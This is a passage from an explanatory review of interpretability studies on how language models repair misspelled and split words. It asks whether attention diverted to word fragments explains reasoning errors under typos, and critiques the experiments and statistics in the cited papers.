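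They then added typos to words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. In the best layer, the model's vector was closest to the correctly spelled word for about 40% of these typos, and for 66% this happened in at least one layer. The test is strict, since a vector can carry most of a word's meaning without being closest to it, but the result suggests that repair often fails.

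Attention within a word is strongest early in the network. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended heavily to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention fell by up to 90%. For single-token words, Kaplan and colleagues found less attention to the preceding token in the first layers and more in the later ones.

The feed-forward networks also contribute much to recovering split words. Some of their outputs resembled the whole word, and when researchers removed these, the model recovered only 18% of split words, down from 85%. Removing the same number of other outputs had little effect. The researchers also split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name, but only to 74% when they removed random ones.

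Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested what attention contributes to merging the pieces of a split word. They used pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or", which share their last piece. Llama2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from its pieces and "error" badly. When they copied the attention output at "or" in the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, that position came to represent "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the unaltered run and a successful reconstruction. The same copying closed only about 6% of the gap for ordinary two-word phrases, which need no merging.

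Almost all of the effect came through the value vectors of the first piece. Copying the attention patterns alone changed almost nothing, so an attention map would look almost the same whether the model had merged a word well or badly. Attention is still necessary, because without it the value vectors would never reach the last piece.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly spelled questions split into single letters and blocked attention between letters of the same word. Accuracy fell substantially when they blocked it from the early layers onward, but much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced the number of whole words they could detect inside the models. The mask they define also stops each letter from attending to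 itself, which may account for some of these effects.

However, successful merging doesn't fully explain which models cope well. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 points when it received words as single letters, although Yang and colleagues could detect at most 54% of the words inside the model. Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8 points, even though 70% of the words were detectable.

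All three of these causal experiments used correctly spelled words. They show how models join the pieces of a word, but a misspelling adds a second problem, because the pieces don't quite spell the intended word.

### One head that merges "com", "pt" and "uer"

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for the parts of Llama-3.2-1B that correct typos. It identifies a subword-merging head in the first layer, which moves information between tokens of the same word. When asked for the meaning of "comptuer", the model answered that it meant a computer. When the head's output was set to zero, the model answered that the word meant "to be a part of something". Setting the output to zero had no noticeable effect on correctly spelled text.

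The model then had to correct single misspelled words. The measure was the difference between the logit of the correct word and the logit of the first piece of the misspelling, which the model would write if it repeated the mistake. Of all the model's heads, only the subword-merging head had a large effect on this difference when removed.

The result covers only isolated words that had their first two letters swapped and that the model had corrected successfully. Removing one head at a time can also miss a head that matters if other heads can replace it. In an earlier test with whole sentences, several more heads mattered, but that test measured how well the model predicted the entire text, including the misspelled part.

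The post also examines what the head passes on. For "ewather", a misspelling of "weather" that the tokenizer splits into "ew" and "ather", the author converted the head's output at "ather" into the nearest vocabulary tokens. They included "Weld", "ward" and "wallet", but not "weather". Many started with "w", the last letter of "ew", and the author saw the same pattern in most other examples. The head seems to pass on partial information about the earlier piece, and later parts of the model seem to identify the word. Busigin and Pinter likewise found that attention supplies only a weak signal specific to the first piece, and that the feed-forward network then combines this signal with the last piece.

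### Attention to scrambled words

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, measured both repair and attention in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They took 7,556 samples from a reading test and scrambled the inner letters of a long word in each, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. Each target word had at least ten letters and was a single token when spelled correctly. They varied the share of inner letters they scrambled from none to all.

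Their reconstruction score compares two vectors from the same layer:

score = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

Here x_o is the vector at the original word's token, and x_s is the vector at the last fragment of the scrambled word. This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

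At the models' input, the last fragment of a scrambled word had almost nothing in common with the original word, but their similarity score rose through the layers. By the last layer, the score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 70B model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had started to treat them as unrelated words.

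To measure attention, they added up the weights from the last fragment to every fragment of its word, including itself, over all the heads in a layer:

attention to own word = Σ_h Σ_t A_h(last, t)

This total rose with the degree of scrambling in every layer of all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models attend more to a word's form when the word is harder to reconstruct.

However, this total sums the attention weights over a word's fragments, so it can rise simply because there are more fragments. Heavier scrambling probably splits a word into more fragments, which could explain at least part of the steady increase.

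The results for individual heads are harder to explain by counting. In the 1B model, heads 2 and 3 of the first layer attended strongly to scrambled words but hardly at all to intact ones. If both studies number the heads the same way, head 3 is the subword-merging head in the forum post, which used another version of the same model. In that case, one study found the head by measuring attention and the other confirmed its role by removing it, which is good evidence that at least some attention to fragments serves to repair words.

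A model can attend strongly to a word's fragments and still fail to reconstruct the word. In the last layers of the 70B model, attention to the fragments rose sharply while the reconstruction score levelled off and then fell slightly. The most heavily scrambled words received the most attention and had the lowest final scores. Comparing words could therefore make attention appear to prevent reconstruction, just as medicine could appear to cause illness because the sickest patients receive the most of it.

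### Separating misspelling from splitting

A typo usually changes a word's letters and splits the word into more tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues separated these effects in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) by comparing three versions of the same input. They asked models to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and kept only definitions for which the model gave the correct word.

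- **Clean.** The original definition, with "young" as a single token.
- **Misspelled.** A random letter or digit inserted into an important word, such as "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".
- **Re-split.** The correct spelling cut into the same number of tokens as the misspelling, such as "y" and "oung".

If a part of the model responds to the misspelled version but not to the re-split one, the wrong letters are a more likely cause than the extra token. No other typo study discussed so far includes this control.

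The researchers looked for "typo heads", whose attention patterns change most when the input contains a typo. They gave each head a score, s, for how far its attention is from an even spread over the available tokens. Even attention scores lowest, and attention concentrated on a single token scores highest. They then compared the three versions:

Δ = s(misspelled) − max(s(clean), s(re-split))

A positive Δ means the head concentrates its attention more when there is a typo, and a negative Δ means it spreads its attention more widely. In all ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the largest negative values were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these heads repair typos by drawing on the wider context instead of focusing on particular tokens.

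The formula controls for splitting only when Δ is positive. Suppose a head scores 0.60 on the clean version and 0.50 on both the re-split and misspelled versions. Its attention spreads out because of the extra token, and the misspelling makes no further difference. Yet Δ is 0.50 − 0.60, or −0.10, so the head would count as a typo head. Some of the "typo heads" may therefore be responding to the split. Subtracting the smaller of the clean and re-split scores would avoid this error when looking for heads that spread their attention.

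To find out whether these heads matter, the researchers removed the 1.5% of heads with the largest changes and, separately, the same number of random heads. The accuracy of the three Gemma 2 models was as follows:

| Model | Heads removed | Clean definitions (%) | Definitions with one typo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 100 | 86 |
| 2B | Random | 87 | 80 |
| 2B | Typo heads | 81 | 75 |
| 9B | None | 100 | 93 |
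| 9B | Random | 80 | 76 |
| 9B | Typo heads | 89 | 81 |
| 27B | None | 100 | 95 |
| 27B | Random | 35 | 33 |
| 27B | Typo heads | 69 | 67 |

In the 9B and 27B models, removing random heads did more harm than removing typo heads. The heads whose attention patterns change most after a typo are therefore not necessarily the ones the answer depends on most. This is a problem for any explanation of reasoning errors that starts from the most visible change in an attention map.

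Removing typo heads lowered accuracy on clean definitions about as much as on misspelled ones. If these heads mainly repaired typos, removing them should widen the accuracy gap between clean and misspelled definitions. The gap widened only in the 9B model, from 7 points to 8. In the 2B model, it shrank from 14 points to 6.

The comparison with random heads is less reliable than it looks because the researchers ran each experiment only once. They removed only 10 heads from the 9B model and 22 from the 27B model, so a random selection that included one vital head could have caused the large drops. Other model families gave different results. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on misspelled definitions was 88% with the random heads removed and 41% with the typo heads removed. In the Llama models, both removals left accuracy below 20%, too low for a useful comparison.

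Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos disrupt. For example, they think typos disrupt a head in Gemma 2 9B that normally responds to sentence boundaries. Most of the typo heads they examined in that model also attended strongly to the beginning-of-text marker, a typical attention sink.

The team searched the feed-forward networks in the same way for "typo neurons", single values that rise more for misspelled input than for either correct version. Here the control works as intended because the search looks only for increases. Removing the top 0.5% of neurons lowered the 2B model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while removing random neurons did not lower it. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently do more than repair typos.

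### Does the surrounding text help?

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use the wider context to repair typos, while Wang and colleagues conclude that context hardly matters. The two teams tested different things:

| | Wang and colleagues | Tsuji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Long words with scrambled inner letters | Important words with a letter or digit inserted |
| Sign of repair | The last fragment's vector resembles the intact word's | The model still gives the right answer |
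| Evidence about context | Replacing other words with underscores | The layers and attention patterns of typo neurons and heads |

Wang and colleagues tested the role of context more directly, by removing it. The reconstruction score was almost the same with all, half or a quarter of the surrounding words, and dropped only slightly with none. Tsuji and colleagues left the context in place. They inferred that typo neurons use context to repair typos because they found many of these neurons in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with combining information from across the text.

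However, the reconstruction score can't capture all the effects of context, because it measures the vector at the last fragment, and the causal mask prevents that position from receiving information from later words. In "a youneg swan", "swan" can't help the model reconstruct "young" at the position of "neg". But it can still help at the end of the prompt, where the model can combine "swan" with whatever it has recovered from the fragments to produce "cygnet". A model may therefore rely on spelling to repair a word at its own position, and on context to answer correctly even if that repair was incomplete.

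Long words are also easier to recognize without context when misspelled. Few English words resemble "relatinioshp", but "muxh" could be "much" or "mush", and only the surrounding words can show which was meant. Arithmetic questions consist largely of short words and numbers, so the finding that context hardly matters may not apply to them.

### How far the effect of a typo spreads

A typo changes a model's internal vectors, or hidden states, most at the misspelled word, and the effect fades quickly in the text after it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, then compared the hidden states with those from the clean prompts. At the typo, the hidden state rotated by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, but its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, the rotation was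 less than 15% of its size at the typo. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

Near the top of Llama-3.1-8B, a typo rotated the hidden state of the last token in the user's message, ten tokens later, by 4.7°. For comparison, the hidden states at that position for two entirely different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

The smaller change at later positions fits the idea that models usually limit how far a typo's effect spreads, but it doesn't prove that they repair the typo. The hidden state at a later position depends heavily on the token there, which is the same in the correct and misspelled versions, so it would change less than the hidden state at the misspelled word even if the model repaired nothing. A small rotation of the hidden state can also matter if it affects the one piece of information the calculation needs.

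David and colleagues found that the rotation at the misspelled word didn't shrink consistently in deeper layers, whereas Wang and colleagues found that lightly scrambled words became almost identical to the originals by the last layer. One likely reason is that David and colleagues used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. Such a typo may replace one familiar token with another, such as "from" with "form", leaving the model with no fragments to merge and less indication that anything is wrong. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how far the effects of fragmentation spread.

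In arithmetic questions, the typos may also be too close together for their effects to fade. Five typos in a 60-token question are on average 12 tokens apart, so most of its tokens come within ten tokens after a typo.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced how the important information moves between positions. They tested five models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science, commonsense and reading questions that contained scrambled or replaced words. They used activation patching to copy hidden states from a run on the clean question into a run on the corrupted one, at either the corrupted positions or the clean ones, and measured the effect on the correct answer's logit. Patching the corrupted positions had the larger effect in early layers, but patching the clean positions did in later layers, and the effect eventually concentrated at the position where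 the model writes its answer.

By the later layers, then, the damage has either spread to other positions or been repaired, and the content at the misspelled word matters much less. Attention to fragments in the last layers may therefore have little influence on the answer. The depth at which this change happens varied between tasks, and nobody has located it for grade-school arithmetic problems.

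The outcome also depends partly on very early processing. Given one corrupted prompt that the model would get wrong and one it would get right, a simple classifier ranked the failure as riskier about three times in four, using only the hidden state at the end of each prompt after the first layer. Some of this success probably came from detecting how badly the prompt was damaged, because Garg and Beck combined light and heavy corruption in that test.

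They also trained small transformers without feed-forward networks to continue number sequences. Removing heads from one layer of the larger model, even all eight, hardly affected its ability to cope with corrupted numbers. This seems to conflict with the forum post, where a single head determined whether the model succeeded. But each corrupted number was a single token, so it needed no merging. They also averaged their results over layers, which could obscure a large effect in one layer.

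### Repair or distraction?

A model that repairs typos successfully should attend more to the pieces of a misspelled word than to the same word spelled correctly, because it has to merge the pieces. Higher attention to fragments therefore isn't enough to show that the model is distracted. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues observed that suppressing this attention can further lower accuracy on GSM8K, which would be surprising if the attention were only a distraction.

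However, merging alone probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.042 increase in the diversion ratio that Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues measured in their restoration experiment. Suppose a 62-token question contains five misspelled words, each split in two. The last fragments of these words make up about 8% of the query positions. If half of each one's attention goes to its own word, this adds about 0.04 to the diversion ratio in a layer where merging takes place. But if merging takes place in only three of 32 layers, as the attention measurements in Llama2-7B suggest, it adds only about 0.004 to the average over all layers, about a tenth of the measured increase. Merging would explain more of the increase if attention within words stays high in later layers, or if the measurement covers only some query positions.

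The layers where attention to fragments is highest don't match the layers where merging happens very well either. In Llama-3.1-8B, this attention peaks in layers 11 to 15 and 30 to 32, whereas merging happens mostly in the first few layers. Attention in the middle layers may come from later positions that use the word after the model has repaired it. If the last fragment of "muxh" now represents "much", the model should attend to that fragment wherever it would have attended to "much". If the repair failed, the same attention weight would bring back misleading content.

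Two further measurements would help distinguish these possibilities. The first would separate attention from positions within the misspelled word from attention from later positions, since only attention within the word can merge its fragments. The second would check whether the last fragment's vector resembles the intact word's at the layer where later positions attend to it. High attention to a fragment that still doesn't resemble the intended word would be much better evidence of distraction than a high diversion ratio alone.

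## Do larger attention shifts go with more wrong answers?

If misplaced attention causes reasoning errors, models should fail more often on the questions where typos move the most attention. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tested this on several thousand answers and found a weak association. In a smaller analysis of arithmetic questions, the size of the shift had no detectable effect once they accounted for whether the typo was in a number.

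### The odds of a flip

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,160 records from their four open models, covering all four datasets, all four typo rates, and both keyboard noise and character swaps. In every record, the model had answered the clean question correctly. A flip means that it answered the corrupted version wrongly. They related flips to one measurement at a time with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx

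Here p is the probability of a flip, and x is the measurement, scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The regression finds the values of a and β that best fit the records. The odds of a flip are p / (1 − p), so a flip probability of 30% gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Each increase of one standard deviation in x multiplies the odds by e^β, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means the regression finds no association between the measurement and flips.

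| Measurement | Odds ratio | Flip probability after a rise of one standard deviation, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 1.93 | 45% |
| Token overlap with the clean prompt | 0.58 | 20% |
| Added tokens | 1.29 | 36% |
| Diversion ratio | 1.26 | 35% |

All four associations are far too strong to be due to chance if the records are independent, but the records probably aren't. They come from 128 combinations of model, dataset, typo rate and typo type, with about 32 records each, so the same questions probably recur many times. If each question appeared 32 times and its outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the true standard errors would be about twice as large as those calculated by assuming independence. Even then, the association with diversion would be too strong to attribute to chance.

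The meaning of the association is less clear, because these regressions control for nothing else. A higher typo rate increases the diversion ratio and also makes a question harder to read, so any measurement that grows with the number of typos would predict flips, even if it had no effect on the answer.

Pooling the models could also hide part of a real association. Qwen3.5-9B has a much higher diversion ratio than Llama-3.1-8B, but it lost less of its clean accuracy with character swaps at r = 0.1 (19% on average, compared with Llama's 23%). Within a single model, diversion might predict flips better than the pooled ratio of 1.26 suggests.

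Zhu and colleagues also compared flipped and unflipped answers at different typo rates. Flipped answers had higher diversion ratios, most clearly at low and moderate rates, so the number of typos probably doesn't explain the whole association. Differences between tasks and models still could.

They also fitted a model with both fragmentation and added tokens, so each odds ratio describes the effect of one measurement while the other stays the same. The ratio for fragmentation rose to 2.84, and the one for added tokens fell to 0.61. Taken literally, the 0.61 would mean that extra tokens protect the language model from errors.

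A more likely explanation is that the number of added tokens reflects the length of the original question. A fragmentation of 0.08 means about 5 new tokens in a 60-token arithmetic problem but 16 in a 200-token reading passage. At equal fragmentation, records with more added tokens tend to come from longer prompts. Many of those are probably BoolQ passages, and BoolQ loses less accuracy than the other datasets. A statistical model that included the dataset as a variable could test this.

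Zhu and colleagues don't report a model that includes both fragmentation and diversion for all 4,160 records. That comparison would be the most relevant to attention because it would show whether diversion predicts flips among questions with equally fragmented text.

### Less diversion on GSM8K, but larger losses

Differences between datasets also fit poorly with the idea that more diversion means more errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K has a lower diversion ratio than BoolQ but loses more accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as several times as large, which is true for character swaps (27.8 points on GSM8K and 8.2 on BoolQ) but not for keyboard noise (18.0 and 11.1 points).

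Part of this gap comes from guessing, since Llama's clean score of 83.4% on BoolQ is only 33.4 points above chance. The table below gives Llama's losses at r = 0.1 as shares of its accuracy above chance, taking chance as 50% for BoolQ and PIQA, 25% for HellaSwag and zero for GSM8K.

| Dataset | Diversion in Llama-3.1-8B | Share lost, keyboard noise | Share lost, character swap |
|---|---|---|---|
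| BoolQ | Higher | 33% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Higher | 49% | 57% |
| GSM8K | Lower | 26% | 40% |
| PIQA | Lower | 67% | 50% |

On this scale, keyboard noise reduces accuracy more on BoolQ than on GSM8K, so the contrast holds only for character swaps. PIQA is a better counterexample because its diversion is also relatively low, yet it loses at least half of its above-chance accuracy with either kind of typo. Across the four datasets, more diversion doesn't appear to go with larger losses. But a comparison of four datasets that differ in length, subject and answer format can't rule out such a relationship within each dataset.

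Zhu and colleagues suggest that misspellings lead to more wrong answers when the model can't recover the damaged information from elsewhere in the text. A BoolQ passage may contain several clues to its answer, while an arithmetic problem usually gives each quantity once.

### Typos that hit a number

To test this idea, Zhu and colleagues analysed 237 GSM8K records with character swaps at r = 0.1, all of which the models had answered correctly from the clean prompt. This time they put three measurements into one regression: whether a typo had hit a number, what fraction of the tokens were corrupted, and the diversion ratio. They gave each of the four models its own baseline to remove overall differences between models, such as Qwen's generally high diversion. Their standard errors allowed for the same question appearing more than once.

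Only typos in numbers were significantly associated with flips (p = 8.4 × 10⁻⁸). The flip rate was 77% when a typo had hit a number and 33% otherwise, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 6.8. The association between diversion and flips could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65).

Diversion may still have an effect. The odds ratio for the corrupted fraction was 1.41, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 3.45. If the estimate for diversion is similarly imprecise, an effect as large as the earlier 1.26 could easily have gone undetected. Diversion and the corrupted fraction also tend to rise together, because more fragments collect more attention, and their effects are hard to separate in a regression with few records. Using a single typo rate reduces the variation in both.

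The diversion ratio also tests Gan and colleagues' claim about words such as "increased" and "by 150%" only indirectly, because it groups all intact words together. Attention mass on the words needed for the calculation might predict flips better, but nobody has published a regression that tests this.

The effect of a typo hitting a number is large, but it may not be entirely causal. Random typos are more likely to hit a number in problems with many numbers, and those problems probably also take more steps to solve. The regression doesn't control for how many numbers or steps a problem has.

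### When the typo changes the right answer

Suppose a question asks how much a house worth $80,000 gained in value if it rose by 150%. The answer is $120,000. If a typo swaps two digits and changes 150% to 510%, the correct answer becomes $408,000. A model that gives this answer has read the altered question and calculated correctly, but the benchmark records a flip because its answer key still lists $120,000.

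Nothing in the corrupted question shows that 510% is a mistake. When discussing repairs, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that no spelling corrector could recover the original. Yet they describe their typos as preserving the meaning of the question and count these flips as reasoning failures.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes the same kind of edit deliberately, slightly changing one number in arithmetic problems that a model has solved. A model that reasons should give a new answer, while one that has memorized the problem may repeat the old one. By this standard, some of the flips on GSM8K are evidence of good reasoning. Some of the 23% of answers that stayed "correct" after a typo in a number may be evidence of memorization, although the number may also have been irrelevant, or swapping its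 digits may have left it unchanged, as with "11".

A changed number can also cause a real mistake, since a model may solve a problem with small numbers and fail the same problem with larger ones. Grading the model against the correct answer to the edited question would identify these mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues report only grades against the original answers.

They also don't report how many of their typos hit numbers, but a rough estimate is possible. If a question has 50 words, four of them numbers, and five random words get a typo, the chance of hitting at least one number is about 35%. If 77% of answers flip when a number is hit and 33% flip otherwise, 48% would flip overall. Only 33% would flip if typos in numbers were no more harmful than the rest, so the damage to numbers would account for about a third of all flips. The true share could be lower, because a single digit has no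 neighbouring digit to swap with. Anyone with the prompts could count the damaged numbers exactly by comparing the digits before and after the edits.

The same problem may affect R2ATA, the benchmark that Gan and colleagues released. Its web page, *Reasoning Robustness to Adversarial Typo Attacks*, lists four types of typo and mentions no exception for numbers. These could turn "150" into "160", "15", "1150" or "1 50". Altered numbers may be less of a problem there, because the search favoured nouns and words such as "much" and "many", but Gan and colleagues' paper doesn't give a count either.

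Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving numbers unchanged. Their typo generator, MulTypo, skips a list of strings in each language, including digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". They say this makes the typos slightly less realistic but keeps altered values from distorting the results.

Comparing MulTypo with a naive typo generator also hints that numbers matter. At a typo rate of 70%, the naive generator's errors lowered arithmetic scores by 26.8 points more than MulTypo's did, but lowered scores on the other four tasks (inference, reading, general knowledge and translation) by only 0.7 to 5.7 points more. If the naive generator doesn't skip numbers, altered values could explain much of the gap on arithmetic. This evidence is only suggestive, because arithmetic scores also have more room to fall than multiple-choice scores.

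Altered numbers could also explain why Zhu and colleagues found swaps much more harmful than keyboard noise on GSM8K but not on the other datasets. Hu and colleagues, who left numbers intact, found swaps less harmful on GSM8K. For this explanation to work, swaps would have to be fairly harmless in ordinary words but not in numbers, and keyboard noise would have to alter numbers less often than swaps do, perhaps because the program has neighbouring keys for letters but not for digits.

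Typos in ordinary words still cause errors. A third of the answers flipped when no number contained a typo, more than random variation between runs is likely to explain. Arithmetic scores for the Gemma models that Zhao and colleagues tested fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words had typos, even though the numbers were intact.

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) gives an example from GSM8K in which someone has 16 eggs, eats three, uses some in muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The misspellings the paper lists are all in small words, such as "por" for "for" and "im" for "in". The model subtracted the three eggs but not those used in the muffins, so it answered $26 instead of $18. The paper wrongly calls the muffins irrelevant, but the correct answer requires subtracting four eggs for them. One would expect lost attention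 to cause this kind of omission, but a single wrong answer can't show that it did.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their regression that the harder the evidence is to replace, the more harm it does to divert attention from it. The finding about numbers gives this little support, because when 150% becomes 510%, the original number is no longer in the prompt, and a model that attended perfectly to the new one would still give the "wrong" answer. The regression is better evidence that damaged content flips answers than that diverted attention does.

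### Misspelling an irrelevant sentence

In the regressions, the typos fell on random words. Zhu and colleagues controlled their placement in another experiment, using GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K problems to which Shi and colleagues had added irrelevant sentences. In the problem about the house, such a sentence might be "A neighbour owns 12 bicycles." Zhu and colleagues used character swaps at r = 0.1 to make two corrupted versions of each problem, one with typos in the text needed for the answer and one with typos in an irrelevant passage of equal length. They tested the four models on 400 examples in all.

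| Misspelled text | Loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the answer | 21.0 | 14.5 to 28.0 |
| Irrelevant | 2.5 | −1.2 to 6.2 |
| Difference | 18.5 | 12.2 to 25.0 |

They report that attention shifted towards the misspelled words in both versions. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the attention account, in which fragments cause errors by drawing attention away from everything else. If that were right, fragments in the irrelevant sentence would also cause errors, because they too draw some attention away from the words that matter. Such an effect is possible, but it is probably no larger than about 6 points, so most of the 21-point loss must depend on something specific to the relevant text.

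Attention could still explain this. If a typo in "increased" makes the model attend less to that word, the answer may suffer, whereas less attention to "bicycles" does no harm. But damaged content or altered numbers would produce the same result. Changing 150% to 510% changes the right answer, while changing 12 bicycles to 21 does not. Repeating the experiment with all numbers protected would rule out altered numbers as an explanation.

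The comparison also depends on how much attention shifted in each version, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. The position of the irrelevant sentence matters too. Because of the causal mask, typos in a sentence near the end can't affect how the model processes the facts before it, while typos in the facts can affect everything after them. Moving the irrelevant sentence to the beginning would make the comparison fairer, because its typos could then affect how the model processes the facts.

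### Longer prompts without typos

Misspelled questions are usually longer in tokens, so length might cause some of the errors. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding neutral words to 500 GSM8K questions until they were as long as the misspelled versions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B at r = 0.1 were:

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4 |
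| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2 |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2 |
| Character swap | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2 |

They compare keyboard noise with padding and conclude that fragmentation lowers accuracy beyond any effect of length. But the two accuracy scores differ by only 2 points, or 10 questions out of 500, and each has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the scores were independent, the margin of error on their difference would be about 5.9 points, almost three times the difference.

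Using the same questions in both versions makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 10 questions would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 26 questions were answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. Hu and colleagues ran identical questions twice, and at the rate they saw, about 37 of 500 answers would switch between right and wrong without any change to the text.

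Character swaps gave the opposite result. They caused almost exactly as much fragmentation as keyboard noise, but accuracy was 2 points higher than with padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit and rely on the larger regression instead. The experiment does show that a few extra tokens do little harm, since fillers made the questions longest and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it doesn't show that fragmentation does more harm.

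The losses are also much smaller than in the paper's main results, even though the model, dataset and typo rate are the same. Keyboard noise lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in this experiment, compared with 18.0 in the main results, and swaps lowered it by 1.2 points, compared with 27.8. The typos in this experiment may have left numbers unchanged, which could explain the difference. Both of the smaller losses are close to the averages that Hu and colleagues found with numbers intact, and in both studies swaps did less harm than keyboard noise. This is a guess, but the released prompts should be enough to check it.

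Another problem is that the fragmentation figures don't seem to match the paper's definition. Fillers added four tokens to an average of 59, which would be a fragmentation of about 0.07 under that definition, but the table gives 0.010. In every row, the reported value is exactly 1 minus the token overlap, so it seems to measure the share of the original tokens that disappeared. Replacing "150" with "510" would then count as fragmentation even if both are single tokens. If the 4,160 records use a similar measure, some of the odds ratio of 1.93 may reflect altered numbers or words instead of split ones.

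### Homophones and scanning errors

Two more controls vary how much the text fragments. Homophone errors imitate speech recognition, which may write "their" for "there". Scanning errors imitate software that reads printed pages and confuses similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m". Zhu and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.3-70B, using 100 questions from each of two datasets:

| Error | Rate | Fragmentation on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy (%) | BoolQ accuracy (%) |
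|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.000 | 95 | 88 |
| Homophone | 0.1 | 0.000 | 93 | 91 |
| Homophone | 0.2 | 0.000 | 94 | 89 |
| Keyboard noise | 0.1 | 0.035 | 90 | 89 |
| Character swap | 0.1 | 0.048 | 79 | 89 |
| Scanning | 0.1 | 0.061 | 91 | 89 |
| Scanning | 0.2 | 0.154 | 93 | 91 |

At the higher rate, scanning errors caused more than three times as much fragmentation on GSM8K as character swaps, but accuracy was 14 points higher with scanning errors. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Fragmentation evidently can't predict how much accuracy falls across different kinds of error, even if it predicts this well among keyboard errors and swaps.

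Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for harm. In their view, scanning errors produce familiar fragments that the model can handle, while swaps produce unfamiliar ones. They don't report a measure of how familiar the fragments are, such as their frequency in ordinary text.

Another possible explanation is that swaps can turn one number into another. A scanning error might turn "150%" into "15O%", with a letter O for the zero, which a model can still read correctly. A swap can turn it into "510%", with no sign that the number was ever different. This would explain why swaps lowered accuracy by 16 points on GSM8K but not at all on BoolQ, where the answer seldom depends on one number. It would also mean that swaps can do harm without fragmentation, since the new number can be a single token just like the old one.

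The homophone control is weak evidence that fragmentation is necessary for errors. Homophones are real words, so they avoid unusual fragments but also usually leave the meaning clear. If the program used the same measure of fragmentation as the length-matched experiment, a value of exactly zero may mean that it changed very few words. Neither control has diversion ratios, so these results test only the link between fragmentation and errors.

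### Splitting words without misspelling them

A cleaner test of fragmentation changes how the text divides into tokens without changing any characters. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this by randomly splitting tokens into shorter ones from the model's vocabulary. For example, "probable" can become "prob" and "able". Apart from random variation between runs, any new error must come from the splitting.

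They made 30 versions of each question at each of five splitting rates, from a fifth of the tokens to every token that could be split. Their main model, OLMo-2 7B Instruct, could usually still identify the task. On 164 programming tasks, however, it failed more often with split tokens than with normal tokens or with typos (neighbouring keys and doubled letters). The comparison with typos isn't quite even, because the split prompts were longer than the misspelled ones and the typos affected only the written description of each task.

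Fragmentation can therefore cause errors without any misspelling, which supports part of Zhu and colleagues' account. The size of the effect seems to vary greatly between models, as it did when Yang and colleagues split correctly spelled words into single letters.

Jain and colleagues didn't measure attention, but their method could improve the regression on flips. Researchers could randomly split words in GSM8K questions, measure how much more or less attention the pieces get than the intact words, and test whether larger shifts go with more errors. Splitting words would not change the right answer, so edited numbers could not explain the result.

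## Does restoring attention restore the right answer?

If misplaced attention causes wrong answers, restoring it should correct them. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tested this on arithmetic questions with swapped letters. When they made the models attend to each misspelled question as they had attended to the clean one, the models got fewer answers right than with the typos alone. This is evidence against the simplest version of the attention explanation, although the method of restoring attention seems to reduce accuracy itself.

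### How activation patching works

The experiment is a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on a similar one. If the answer changes, those values contain information that distinguishes the two prompts. The patch can replace the whole residual stream at a position or only the attention weights of a single head.

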